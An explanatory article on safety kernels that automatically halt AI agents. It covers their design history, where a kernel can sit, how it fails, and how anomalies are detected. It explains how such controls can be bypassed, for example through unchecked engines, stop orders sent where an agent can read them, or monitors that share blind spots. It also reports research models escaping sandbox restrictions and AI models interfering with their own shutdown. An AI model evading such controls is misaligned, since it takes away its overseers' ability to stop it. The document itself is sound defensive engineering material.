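# Automatic safety-kernel shutdown of AI systems: how it is designed and how it fails

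## What a safety kernel is and why it acts without waiting for a person

A safety kernel is a small component, separate from an AI system, that can stop or restrict that system without its cooperation. When something critical goes wrong, it acts automatically and may cut off the model's output, block an action, withdraw access to data or hand control to a simpler system. The idea is much older than modern AI. It comes partly from military computer security in the early 1970s, which needed to protect secret files on shared machines, and partly from chemical plants and nuclear reactors, which have separate equipment for shutting the process down.

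A safety kernel acts without waiting for a person mainly because people respond too slowly. Suppose a company sets an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools) to clear unused files from its cloud storage, and the agent issues a command about every four seconds. At three in the morning it starts copying customer records to an address outside the company, and a monitoring program reports a critical anomaly. The engineer on call is asleep. Even if the engineer takes only ten minutes to wake up, log in, read the alert and identify the agent, the agent issues about 150 more commands in that time. Long tasks make such incidents more likely because persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

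The model itself is a very large table of numbers and does nothing on its own. An inference engine, the software that runs a model on chips, produces the model's output one fragment of text at a time. When the output is a command, ordinary software passes it to a tool, such as a browser, a file system or a payment service, and returns the result to the model so that it can produce the next command. A job is one running piece of work that uses a model, such as the agent session above, a training experiment or an evaluation. The model, software and tools together make up the governed system, which is what the kernel can stop. A stop may reach only some of these parts. For example, cutting off output at the inference engine prevents any new command, but a copying program that the agent started a minute earlier will carry on copying.

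### From alarm to restart

In the storage example a kernel would work through six steps: detection, grading, decision, action, latch and reset.

A detector is anything that reports an anomaly to the kernel. It can be a fixed rule, a classifier trained on past incidents, another language model or a person who has noticed something odd. In this example, it is a fixed rule that nobody may copy the customer table to an address off the approved list. The anomaly is then graded by severity. One mistyped password needs only a log entry, while a bulk export of customer data should be graded critical. The decision is simple, as it should be. If the grade is critical, the kernel fires at once instead of waiting for a person. Engineers call one firing a trip. In this case, the kernel stops the job's model output and withdraws the agent's storage credentials.

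A latch keeps the stop in force until someone deliberately resets it, ideally after somebody has looked at what happened. Without a latch, the agent's software might try again, or a scheduler that relaunches crashed jobs might restart the agent within a minute. A person may also override the kernel by cancelling or reversing a trip. The stop path is the whole chain from the detector, through the decision, to the point where the system can no longer act. A delay anywhere along it gives the agent more time to act.

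*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) describes much the same steps in traffic signals. A hardware unit outside the signal's controller watches for conflicting lights and for gaps between them that are too short, and it forces the signal to flash if it detects either. Flashing is the junction's safe state, meaning that the system can be left in it without causing further harm. Ammann's own kernel is software inside the controller, and it has a latch. After an error, the signal must flash for a minimum period of between 6 and 16 seconds. A separate operation must then clear the error, and normal working resumes with every light red. Ammann's specification does not say who or what clears the error. For an AI agent, a timer would be a poor way to do this, because whatever caused the anomaly would probably still be there when the time ran out.

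### Security kernels and plant shutdown systems

In 1972 a panel of specialists studied how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes how a single hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. Designers had planned only for accidents, and adding protection to a finished system did not work. Every team known to have tried to break into such systems had succeeded, but the panel considered break-in attempts a poor test, because a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. An AI agent that writes and runs code is in much the same position as a hostile user, whether or not it is hostile.

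The panel proposed the reference monitor, a single isolated mechanism through which every access to data must pass. The computer scientist John Rushby (1993) lists three requirements for it in *Critical System Properties*. It must be complete, meaning that no access can bypass it. It must be tamper-proof, meaning that the programs it restricts cannot alter it. It must also be correct, which in practice means small and simple enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

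A security kernel, the usual way to build a reference monitor on ordinary hardware, is a stripped-down operating system that manages the hardware's protection features and does little else. All the users' programs, and ideally most of the operating system, run within the limits it sets, so security doesn't depend on that software. Ammann writes that designers of security kernels even assume a malicious adversary wrote all of it. In practice, designers usually had to move other functions into the kernel to get acceptable speed and leave some security-critical programs outside it with special privileges, which increased the amount of software that people had to trust.

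Another way to limit that trust is to keep components physically apart. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed treating a secure system as a distributed one, whose security comes partly from physical separation and partly from trusted functions that mediate between the parts. Industrial plants rely on separation even more. A chemical plant has a control system that keeps temperatures and pressures where they should be, and a separate safety instrumented system that shuts down all or part of the plant when a hazardous condition appears. The safety system has sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with preset limits, and final elements, such as valves, that act on the process. If a vessel gets too hot, the logic solver closes the valve on the heating fluid. The two systems use the same kinds of parts, but engineers keep them independent because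 a fault in the control system may be what overheated the vessel.

Plant engineers also ask how quickly the shutdown must reach a safe state to prevent the accident, and they call this the process safety time. For the storage agent it is only seconds, because a handful of commands is enough to lose the records, so there is no time to wake someone up.

A reference monitor checks each request before it goes through, whereas a safety instrumented system lets the process run and steps in when a reading crosses a limit. A safety kernel for AI can combine the two by checking every request for model output against a list of stopped jobs and adding a job to the list when a detector reports a critical anomaly.

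### What a kernel can guarantee

Security kernels protect secrets, and it was not obvious that the same structure would prevent accidents. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, argued that a kernel can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. Rushby's 1993 survey restates the argument that kernels are not effective against faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should.

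A kernel controls the software above it only by leaving facilities out, so it cannot make that software compute anything correctly. If the kernel offers no way to send data to an outside address, and no other way exists, then no program above the kernel can send data there, however sophisticated or broken the program may be. Designers can use this mainly to control which process can reach which other process, through what channel, and in what order. Rushby's example is "ready, aim, fire". A kernel can ensure that firing never comes before aiming, but whether the aim is any good depends on the aiming software. A kernel could also compel good behaviour by making the approved way of doing something the only way, but Rushby calls this a second-order effect, since it still depends on the absence of alternatives.

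Ammann sets out two conditions that follow from this. The kernel must control every variable that the safety rule mentions, and nothing that happens outside the kernel may be able to make the rule false. Rushby's formal version of the second condition is

∀ α ∈ op* : P(α)

where op stands for all the operations inside or outside the kernel, op* for all possible sequences of them, and P for the safety rule. In words, the rule holds after any sequence of operations whatever. The formula also makes it plain why omissions escape. Among the possible sequences is one in which the software above the kernel does nothing at all. "No payment goes to an unlisted account" survives that sequence. "The patient gets a breath every four seconds" does not.

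Suppose an agent handles a firm's invoices, and a kernel between the agent and the bank holds the only credentials. The kernel blocks any transfer above $10,000 to an account that isn't on the approved list. Both of Ammann's conditions hold, because the amount and payee pass through the kernel and the agent has no other route to the bank. The guarantee is therefore strong, and neither a bug in the agent's software nor a forged invoice that misleads the model can break it. But it covers only what the rule forbids, so the kernel would allow five transfers of $9,000 to an unapproved account. A rule that limits the running total would close that gap. Knight and Wika's *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* gives a rule of this kind for an experimental device that steers a small magnet through a patient's brain, which requires the total X-ray dose in one operation to stay below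 100 millirem. A rule against paying forged invoices would fail Ammann's first condition, because the kernel has no control over whether an invoice is genuine. The second condition would fail if somebody had saved a company credit card in the agent's browser, because the agent could then pay without going through the kernel.

A safety kernel works less well for a ventilator, because "off" is not a safe state. The kernel can block any air pressure above a set limit, since excess pressure is a fault of commission. But if the software that times the breaths becomes erratic and the kernel cuts it off, the patient gets no air, which is certain to cause harm when the erratic software only might have. The patient needs a second, simpler controller that takes over at a fixed rate, and that controller must itself be reliable because it is now keeping the patient alive. Rushby makes a similar distinction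 between aircraft flight control, which has no safe alternative to normal service and so needs techniques that keep the service going, and cases like the accidental release of a weapon, which suit techniques for excluding bad events.

Engineers do use kernels to enforce some rules that require an action. Knight and Wika also studied the University of Virginia's research reactor and found 43 safety rules for it, many of which are conditions for an emergency shutdown, such as power above 125% of the maximum. Another rule requires the position of the regulating rod to be adjusted at least once per second, according to the reactor's power. A kernel could detect that a second had passed without an adjustment and shut the reactor down, but it could not supply the right adjustment. Shutdown is an acceptable substitute because a reactor, unlike a ventilator, has a safe state to go to.

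Many of the actions people fear from an AI agent, such as sending data out, deleting it, spending money or breaking into other machines, can be stopped safely. Stopping an agent that is balancing a power grid, or is halfway through a change to a live database, is more like switching off a ventilator, because the stop itself can cause harm.

### Guardrails, monitors and stop buttons

Many agents have a guardrail in their own software that checks each tool call before it runs and blocks the bad ones. Even a good guardrail of this kind can fail when the agent's software fails. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) gives the rule among embedded software engineers that a single task should not both perform an action and monitor it for faults, since a task that gets the action wrong will probably get the monitoring wrong too. Knight and Wika make a related complaint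 about some designs called safety kernels, whose services enforce the rules only if the application uses them properly. A kernel in Rushby's sense enforces the rules whatever the application does. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) explains that this is needed in practice because a real kernel has to run alongside large amounts of software that is unreliable or of unknown quality, and nobody can verify all of it.

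Checks close to the action have better information. The hardware unit in a traffic signal enforces the same 2.6-second minimum changeover between conflicting directions at every junction. If a traffic engineer has specified six seconds for one junction, the unit will still accept five. Only a check inside the controller, which holds that junction's timings, can catch the error. Ammann therefore argues for having both kinds of check, and AI agents probably need both too.

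A monitor that only sends alerts cannot stop a run, and a person who sees an alert in time may not stop it promptly either. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions of its training environment. The monitoring system caught this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

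A stop button works only when a person presses it, which is fine for a slow process that somebody is watching. Some designs are only partly automatic. The monitor that OpenAI added to its long-running sessions can pause a session without waiting for a person, so it can act when nobody is watching. It also alerts the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false, but who is also waiting for the task to finish.

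At critical severity, operators lack the time and room to rescue a malfunctioning system, and an automatic stop gives them both. Once the agent is at rest in a safe state, a person can spend an hour on the question instead of four seconds. Rushby, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents, writes that safety benefits from this kind of slack and that many observers deplore computer systems that leave none. A safety kernel looks like such a system, but the objection has more force against one that fires for minor anomalies or whose shutdowns nobody can reverse.

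### When the kernel itself goes wrong

A spurious trip is a shutdown when nothing critical was happening. Rushby gives the example of a fire-suppression system, which engineers add to remove one hazard but which introduces another, since it may go off without a fire. Failure on demand is the opposite error, in which the kernel does not stop a system that needed stopping. This is harder to discover in advance, because a kernel that will fail looks the same as one that will work until it is needed, so plants test their shutdown systems regularly. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A more sensitive detector misses fewer critical events but raises more false alarms, and after enough of those somebody may set an inhibit, a setting that prevents the kernel from firing, and forget to remove it.

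If the kernel is unavailable because its server has crashed or the network is down, a fail-closed design blocks the governed system, while a fail-open design lets it continue. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, is fail-closed. The same choice arises when the kernel works but its detector does not. In Knight and Wika's surgical device, the currents that drive the magnet must drop to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second or if the cameras lose sight of it while it is moving.

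Whether a system fails safely can depend on a few lines of code. Rushby borrows an example from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a reactor's protection program compares several readings with their limits and marks those beyond the limit as "tripped". Certain combinations of tripped readings shut the reactor down. The obvious program starts with every reading untripped and checks them in turn. If it stalls halfway, it may never reach a dangerous reading, and the reactor keeps running. A better program starts with every reading tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. If that program stalls, the reactor shuts down needlessly, which makes the plant unreliable but not unsafe. A fail-closed kernel likewise stops the system it guards when the kernel itself crashes. A storage agent would then lose a night's work, but a ventilator would cut off its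 patient's air.

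## How the kernel is separated from the system it governs

A safety kernel can act without the governed system's cooperation only if that system cannot alter the kernel, switch it off or bypass it. AI models have sometimes interfered with monitoring or with their own shutdown. Even an agent with no such tendency could damage the kernel by accident, for example by changing its files while tidying other configuration files.

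Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people halt and correct it. Some have tried to make systems corrigible through their incentives, for example by making a system uncertain enough about what people want that it defers to them. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) instead focus on how an operator sets the system up, so that corrigibility doesn't depend on the system's incentives.

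A designer can put the kernel in the agent's process, in a separate process, at the inference engine, under a hypervisor (software that divides one machine into isolated ones) or in hardware. A kernel further from the agent's process is harder for the governed system to reach, but it usually has less information about what the system is doing.

### Inside the agent's process

Most safety controls for agents run in the same process (a running program with its own region of memory) as the agent's software. Galileo Agent Control, released in March 2026, is one example. A developer attaches a marker to a function in the agent's code. Each time the agent calls that function, the control compares the input or output with a central policy and raises an error if the policy forbids it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April, hooks into the popular agent frameworks in much the same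 way.

A check in this position has access to the most information, including the model's prompt, its draft answer and the result of every intermediate step, even steps that never leave the process. Galileo's designers chose this position because a gateway at the edge of the agent would inspect only what crosses that edge. The check is also simple to implement, as an ordinary function call inside the program that a developer can add with a line or two of code.

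Whatever controls the process also controls the check. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that the resulting failures all follow from where the control is located, so designers should stop treating them as separate bugs to patch. Coverage also depends on the developers, because any function they don't mark goes unchecked. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of agent governance tools in general, and note that Microsoft describes its own toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

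Such checks are still useful against ordinary mistakes, and they are good at judging content. Dobrin and Chmiel would like tools such as Galileo's to supply the policy and a separate kernel to enforce it, but someone would first have to write software to translate between the two.

### In a separate process

The operating system keeps each process out of the others' memory, so a fault in the agent's process cannot overwrite a kernel running in a separate process. The agent's software sends the kernel a description of a proposed action, and the kernel returns a permission or a refusal.

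This doesn't help much if the agent's software decides whether to send the description. A Microsoft community blog post describes a pattern called the Authorization Fabric, in which a separate service judges each action, but the agent's own software has to call the service and follow its decision. The post rightly tells builders to make sure no tool can run without the call, but nothing in the pattern enforces this.

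Dobrin and Chmiel of ARYA Labs published their kernel in June 2026 to address this problem. They list four properties that a control needs to bind an AI system that can reach its own controls. The first is process separation, which means the agent can query the kernel but cannot write to its code, configuration, decision logic or stored data. The second is that every consequential action must pass through the kernel before it takes effect, with no other path available.

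The third property is failing closed. The agent's side must treat a request as refused if it cannot reach the kernel, gets an error, cannot read the reply or cannot verify the signature. The agent must also not start without a working kernel, and it must stop taking consequential actions if it later loses contact with the kernel.

The last property is that every action the kernel allows must leave an entry in a log that outsiders can check, and the chain of entries must be signed with a key the kernel does not hold. This matters because somebody might corrupt the kernel so that it approved everything, and every check that relies on it would then pass. Anyone with the operator's public key could still work out from the policy and the recorded requests what the kernel should have decided, and notice the difference. In the invoice example, this would expose a corrupted kernel, though possibly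 after the money had gone.

Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that none of these properties is new, but they claim that a control over an AI agent needs all four together. The second seems the hardest to achieve because it depends on the whole installation, including details like the credit card saved in the invoice agent's browser.

#### Four checkpoints

The design puts four checkpoints between the agent and the outside world. A gateway in front of the protected services asks for authorisation of each incoming request, which catches requests that bypass the application because of a configuration mistake. Most of the checking happens in a layer of the application that every request must cross to reach a protected function. Another check runs when the software calls a particular tool. Finally, the client library that communicates with the kernel contains a circuit breaker, which refuses actions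 locally once the kernel has been unreachable or has returned errors for long enough.

An action goes ahead only if all four checkpoints allow it. If a developer leaves one out, the software will not build, and a background program looks for allowed actions that did not pass the expected checkpoints.

The four are not fully independent, because they all depend on the same kernel for the decision. A corrupted kernel therefore defeats all of them, which is why the log matters. The client library also runs in the agent's process, where controls deserve little trust by Dobrin and Chmiel's own argument. Its circuit breaker is useful when the kernel crashes, but protection against a misbehaving agent has to come from the gateway and the kernel's separate process.

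#### No kernel, no agent

The software that launches and restarts programs on the operator's machines will not start the agent unless it can reach the kernel. If the kernel later becomes unavailable for longer than the circuit breaker allows, the agent's consequential actions halt. Engineers therefore have less reason to disable a troublesome kernel to get a night's work done, because doing so would stop that work too.

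The kernel's main functions are fixed when engineers compile it, so an agent cannot get a running kernel to accept a new kind of permission. To add one, an operator would have to rebuild and redeploy the kernel. Some rules must change in normal use, such as which software modules a worker may load. A small helper program makes these changes, with limits on who may request them and how broad a new rule can be.

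#### What it can stop and what it costs

A kernel of this kind can block one payment and let the agent continue processing the other invoices. In its developers' own tests, it blocked every attempt by a self-modifying system to change protected code. But it controls only actions, not text, so a forged document can still mislead the model, and a model that can no longer act may continue to produce output.

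The delay depends on load. With 20 simultaneous requests, 99% finished within 497 milliseconds, compared with 920 milliseconds for an earlier version in a slower programming language. Dobrin and Chmiel required 99% to finish within 10 milliseconds on the production system, and the kernel met that limit. Performance got worse at 100 simultaneous requests, and they have not yet measured it under sustained heavy load. Half a second would barely slow an agent that issues a command every four seconds. The engineering is probably the larger burden, since the operator must install four checkpoints, maintain the keys and the log, and write a policy for every action that matters.

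A kernel may approve a tool call after checking its parameters, but the tool's program may still do something on the machine that the parameters did not mention. Zou and colleagues therefore propose binding each permission to system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open files, connect to the network or start other programs. If the agent has permission to read one folder, the operating system would restrict the tool to that folder.

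The operating system cannot do the job alone either, because it has no information about meaning, so it cannot distinguish a file of instructions planted by an attacker from any other file. Zou and colleagues compare this with a network filter that inspects packets and so misses an attack hidden in a database query. Ammann argues for traffic-signal checks both inside and outside the controller because of the same trade-off.

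### At the inference engine

A kernel that guards actions must account for every tool the agent can use, but a kernel at the inference engine avoids this because every new command starts as model output. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that works at the inference engine and was already running across the company's research infrastructure. It covers training experiments, evaluations, large data-processing jobs and other research that uses a model.

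ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describes how a research job gets output from a model. When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with the Control Room service and links the job to an approved safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to run. OpenAI requires a safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. The service records the job and returns an identifier, which the job attaches to each of its requests for model output. An engine generates the output only after checking with the service that the job may still run.

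To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the service a stop instruction with the job's identifier, and the service marks the job as stopped. The job's own code keeps running and may go on requesting output. The next time an engine checks the identifier, the service denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

A job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs, as Diario TI explains. Because the refusal is tied to the job's identifier, the stopped job loses access to every model on every engine, while other jobs on the same engines continue. If the stop applied to one engine or model instead, it would either miss part of the job or interrupt other people's work.

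#### Why the check is not in researchers' code

OpenAI judged the code for research experiments to be the wrong place for critical protections because many teams write it and change it often. A stop function there would be only as reliable as the experiment around it, and an experiment that has gone wrong is the one most likely to need stopping. Inference is much more uniform. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), all of it runs through a small number of centralised code paths, so OpenAI can cover every job by putting the check in a few places.

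The job supplies an identifier, but the engine consults the service, so the job cannot skip the check. This is close to Dobrin and Chmiel's second property, applied to model output instead of actions. Much of Control Room's separation is organisational, because the people who run an experiment are generally not the people who maintain the engines. The model has no more access to the engine's software than a spreadsheet has to the program that opens it.

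An engine could still run without the check. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously searches, using both ordinary programs and AI agents, for engines that somebody has launched without Control Room or with the connection disabled, whether by accident or on purpose. These searches are effectively part of the kernel, since its guarantee holds only if all research inference passes through checked engines. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent assessment showing that it has closed every route around them.

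#### What Control Room can stop and what it costs

Control Room handles identifiers and permissions, while other systems evaluate what the model is doing. It can stop a job's output, but unlike a kernel that guards actions, it cannot block one bad transfer and allow the next. It also does not stop anything the agent has already started, such as the copying program in the storage example. To stop that program, an operator would need to withdraw its storage credentials or shut down the machine it runs on.

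The engines handle so many requests that they briefly reuse recent permissions instead of fetching a new one for each request, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. The design also requires every job to register and every engine to include the check. At the time of the announcement, the engines already failed closed for all research jobs with frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend this to its other research within days.

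Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models that OpenAI sells to other companies. According to Raj, OpenAI says its external service is more centralised and already has ways to take a model offline. Diario TI adds that OpenAI did not say how long that takes. Inside the company, Control Room is meant to work alongside the sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

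### Under a hypervisor

Researchers at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa have built a stricter form of separation for robots and vehicles. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) assume that neither a neural network nor the large operating system it runs on can be trusted. Their design uses a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware. Such hypervisors are small, which leaves less code to attack.

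The hypervisor divides one chip into two isolated domains. The "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network, and the "safe" domain runs a small operating system with predictable timing. In the first experiment, the rich domain had three virtual processors and 2 gigabytes of memory, while the safe domain needed only one processor and 256 megabytes.

That experiment used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a rotating arm. The controller must keep the rod upright by moving the arm, and it has very little time to correct a mistake. The safe domain reads the sensors and passes the readings to the neural network, which returns a motor command. Only the safe domain can drive the motor, and it either applies the network's command or substitutes one from its own simpler controller.

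A safety monitor in the safe domain makes that choice. It takes the two angles and the two speeds, which form a list of four numbers, x, and computes

xᵀPx < 1

where P is a fixed table of sixteen numbers that the designers calculated in advance. The left-hand side is a single score, near zero when the rod is upright and steady. A score below 1 means that the simple controller could still recover the rod from its present position. When the score reaches 1 the simple controller takes over, and the network gets control back only after the score has dropped below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. The monitor never has to understand the neural network. It only has to establish whether the simple controller could still rescue the situation.

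Even with this separation, the rule could in principle fail, because the score reflects only the pendulum's current state and a bad enough command could push it beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor should use a prediction of the next state. They left the prediction out because time and computing resources were limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they report that the problem never arose in their experiments.

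The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. Computing the score takes less than half a microsecond. A round trip to the neural network, including its calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, so the slowest left about 24 microseconds to spare in the control loop. Because this margin is thin and the Linux side offers no firm timing guarantee, the monitor also checks that the network's latest command has arrived on time. If it has not, the simple controller can take over.

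This last feature sets the Sant'Anna design apart from the other two. Control Room and the Unfireable Safety Kernel can withhold things such as model output or permission to act, but neither can do the governed system's job. Sant'Anna's safe domain contains a working substitute, so it can cope with a fault of omission, in which the network goes silent. A pendulum needs this substitute because it falls over if nothing controls it. Most research jobs under Control Room don't need one, since the worst result of halting an experiment is usually lost work. A simple substitute is also much easier to write for a pendulum than for an agent that answers customers' letters.

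Nesti and colleagues also applied the design to a small wheeled rover driving down a corridor with obstacles. Because the equations could not easily capture everything that might go wrong, the monitor used a safety envelope, meaning fixed limits on such things as speed and distance from obstacles. Each new machine needs its own switching rule, which is one of the main drawbacks of the approach. Designers must also decide which domain controls each device, and a poor choice slows the system down. The usual alternative is to run the AI and the safety functions on separate computers, but a drone or small robot may not have room or power for the duplicate hardware.

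The same boundary can contain an AI agent on a server. Someone who runs the agent in a virtual machine can pause the whole machine from outside, including any programs the agent started. A kernel outside the machine can observe processor use and network traffic, though it would struggle to tell a legitimate export of customer records from a theft. Dobrin and Chmiel treat this kind of isolation as a complement to their kernel. The kernel decides what the agent may do, and the sandbox limits the side effects of its actions.

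### In hardware

All the positions so far rely on the chips working as intended. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, objected to this assumption in a conference talk in September 2025, saying that software safety measures take for granted that the hardware is secure and that someone can pull the plug. According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, Ho asked for real-time kill switches in AI computing clusters, measurements that would reveal abnormal behaviour, and secure execution paths in processors and AI chips. Ho's point was that hardware designers should make sure that someone can pull the plug, not that doing so is impossible today.

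These requirements came without a design. For example, the separate hardware unit that monitors traffic signals cannot be altered by faults in the controller's software, but it also cannot enforce the timings of a particular junction.

A hardware stop for AI would probably be similarly coarse. A chip can measure its own power use and data traffic, but these measurements give little indication of whether the model is writing a poem or copying a customer database. Cutting the power could also stop unrelated jobs running on the same engine. Mistakes in a chip are also far more expensive to correct than mistakes in software. Such a switch is best used as a last resort, when the finer controls have stopped responding.

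How separate a safety kernel is from the AI system it governs depends on how people trigger the shutdown. No software can reach a physical switch with its own wiring, but a switch that takes commands from a management computer on the company network is only as secure as that computer.

### What the two sides still share

Even a kernel that runs in its own process or on its own chip can depend on things that the governed system also depends on or can reach. If a shared dependency fails, it can disable both the system and the means of stopping it.

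An engine that loses its network connection to Control Room cannot get permission for any job. Failing closed makes this safe, but it stops the work. A shared network or server can also weaken the isolation between systems. According to CIOL, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past their internet restrictions in July 2026 through weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and reached systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then tightened the isolation between jobs.

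A less visible dependency is the software that manages server clusters. On 11 December 2024 a new monitoring service at OpenAI overloaded this software, and ChatGPT went down. Engineers knew what they needed to remove, but their tools for removing it relied on the same software. A kernel that stopped jobs through that software would have failed too. OpenAI states that it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, but the company would have to trace each dependency to know whether it will.

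If the agent's account has administrator rights on the machine that runs the kernel, running the two as separate processes gives little protection. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the operator protects the host machine, the network and the signing keys by ordinary means, and they keep the operator's private key away from the kernel, for example in a dedicated hardware device. Their tests also assumed that the adversary could not read the signing key. The whole design depends on that assumption, so it deserves at least as much of an operator's attention as the kernel's code.

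The same few people often administer the agent, the kernel and the machines both run on. The Unfireable Safety Kernel does not stop someone from signing a bad policy with the operator's key, although outsiders could detect the misuse from the log. Dobrin and Chmiel have a prototype that would require several people to sign. Until something like it is in use, a careless or dishonest administrator can do more harm than most software faults.

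In the Sant'Anna design, both domains share one chip, one power supply, one hypervisor and the same sensor readings. A broken angle sensor would therefore give wrong data to both the neural network and the safety monitor. A chemical plant's shutdown system avoids this by having its own sensors. Separate sensors may not be worth the extra weight on a rover, but they probably are on a machine that could kill someone.

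#### Where stop orders travel

A stop order should not pass through any channel that the model can read. If the on-call engineers discuss whether to halt an agent in a chat channel that the agent reads for its work, the agent can read about the stop while it is still able to act. Alerts in a log file that the agent can open create the same problem. Sending the stop as a message in the model's own conversation is worse, because it works only if the model complies, and a kernel must not depend on the model's compliance.

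In Control Room, the monitor or a person sends the shutdown order to the service, and the engines then refuse the job's requests. The model gets no message and does not run again for that job. People outside the system can accidentally undermine this separation by discussing an incident where agents can read about it, especially now that companies connect agents to their email, chat and ticketing tools. Incident discussions need a separate channel, and somebody has to check periodically that no agent has access to it.

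#### Detectors built on similar models

The hardest dependency to remove is in the detectors. Diario TI and CIOL report that an AI model monitors what OpenAI's frontier models do during all of their trial-and-error training. A language model suits this job because it can read a long record of commands and judge whether they make sense together, which a fixed rule cannot. But two models with similar training may well have similar blind spots, so a misleading document that convinces the agent may also convince the monitor.

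The effect on the numbers can be large. Suppose one detector misses one critical event in ten, and so does another. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same event about once in a hundred times:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If the two detectors always miss the same events, adding the second leaves the miss rate at one in ten. Real pairs of models presumably fall somewhere in between, and an operator can find out where only by testing both on the same cases.

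Model-based monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of that used by the inference it monitors, according to OpenAI. This makes it hard to justify adding a second monitor that might fail in the same way as the first. A fixed rule, such as the storage agent's ban on copying the customer table to an unlisted address, uses almost no computing power by comparison. It will miss anything its author did not think of, but no document, however persuasive, can stop it from triggering.

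## How an anomaly is judged critical

The kernel simply fires whenever an anomaly is graded critical. Assigning the grade is much harder. The storage agent's export of customer records is a clear case, but many anomalies are ambiguous. An agent that suddenly reads ten times as many files as usual may be stealing them, or it may be preparing an annual report. The grade depends on how strong the evidence is and how bad the suspected event would be, and it helps to judge these separately.

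### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a recorded fact with a limit set in advance. It might forbid connections to unlisted network addresses, or any attempt to write to the kernel's own settings. The same record always produces the same result, and an engineer can work out beforehand what will trigger the rule.

Breaking a single rule is enough to stop a job if two conditions hold. The record of the violation has to come from somewhere the agent cannot alter, such as the kernel's own log of requests, and the forbidden act should have no legitimate use in that job. For example, an agent clearing out old files has no need to edit the kernel's settings, so one attempt is enough. Exceeding a limit of 1,000 customer records an hour is weaker grounds for stopping a job, because legitimate work at the end of the month may exceed it.

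Some harmful conduct consists of steps that are each harmless. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents while they run, detects such conduct with rules about sequences of events. Each rule is a finite-state machine, a program that is in one of a few states at any time and changes state when a particular event occurs. The rule for bank transfers starts in an idle state. When the agent calls the transfer tool, the rule moves to "pending approval", and it accepts the transfer if an agent with a manager's role approves it within 60 seconds. Otherwise it reports a violation. Because that report comes a minute after the tool call, a kernel using the rule would have to hold the transfer until it was approved.

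MI9 usually limits a sequence to fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit it. Records sometimes reach the rules late or out of order, and Wang and colleagues state that this can make MI9 miss a violation but never report a false one. The approval rule looks like an exception, since a timely approval would appear to be missing if its record arrived too late. They also prefer missed violations to false ones, because halting legitimate work often does more harm. That is reasonable for ordinary business rules, but at critical severity, missing a violation usually does more harm.

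### Drift from normal behaviour

A drift detector compares what an agent is doing now with what it normally does, so it doesn't need a list of forbidden acts. MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because an agent behaves differently when it researches a company than when it trades the company's shares.

To compare the mix of commands, MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of frequencies are:

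JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here pᵢ is the usual share of command i and qᵢ is its current share. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no command in common. Suppose 70% of the storage agent's commands usually list files, 25% delete them and 5% copy them. If the shares over the past hour were 40%, 20% and 40%, the divergence would be about 0.14. Whether 0.14 is alarming depends on the threshold, which MI9 sets from how much the agent has varied in the past. For a new agent, MI9 uses a baseline from agents with similar goals or starts with cautious limits. For measurements such as response times, MI9 uses a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

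Wang and colleagues treat drift as a risk factor rather than a violation, which seems right. If a trading agent starts taking positions of unusual size while its goal stays the same, MI9 watches it more closely and limits the size of its positions until a person reviews the case. The detector establishes only that something changed, not whether the change is bad, so drift alone should never stop a job.

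### Classifiers that read a model's internal activity

As a model produces each fragment of text, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in those numbers that accompany a particular kind of behaviour. Anthropic researchers found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation because the model has already done most of it. They also found that probes work well as the first of two stages, followed by a classifier that needs more computation.

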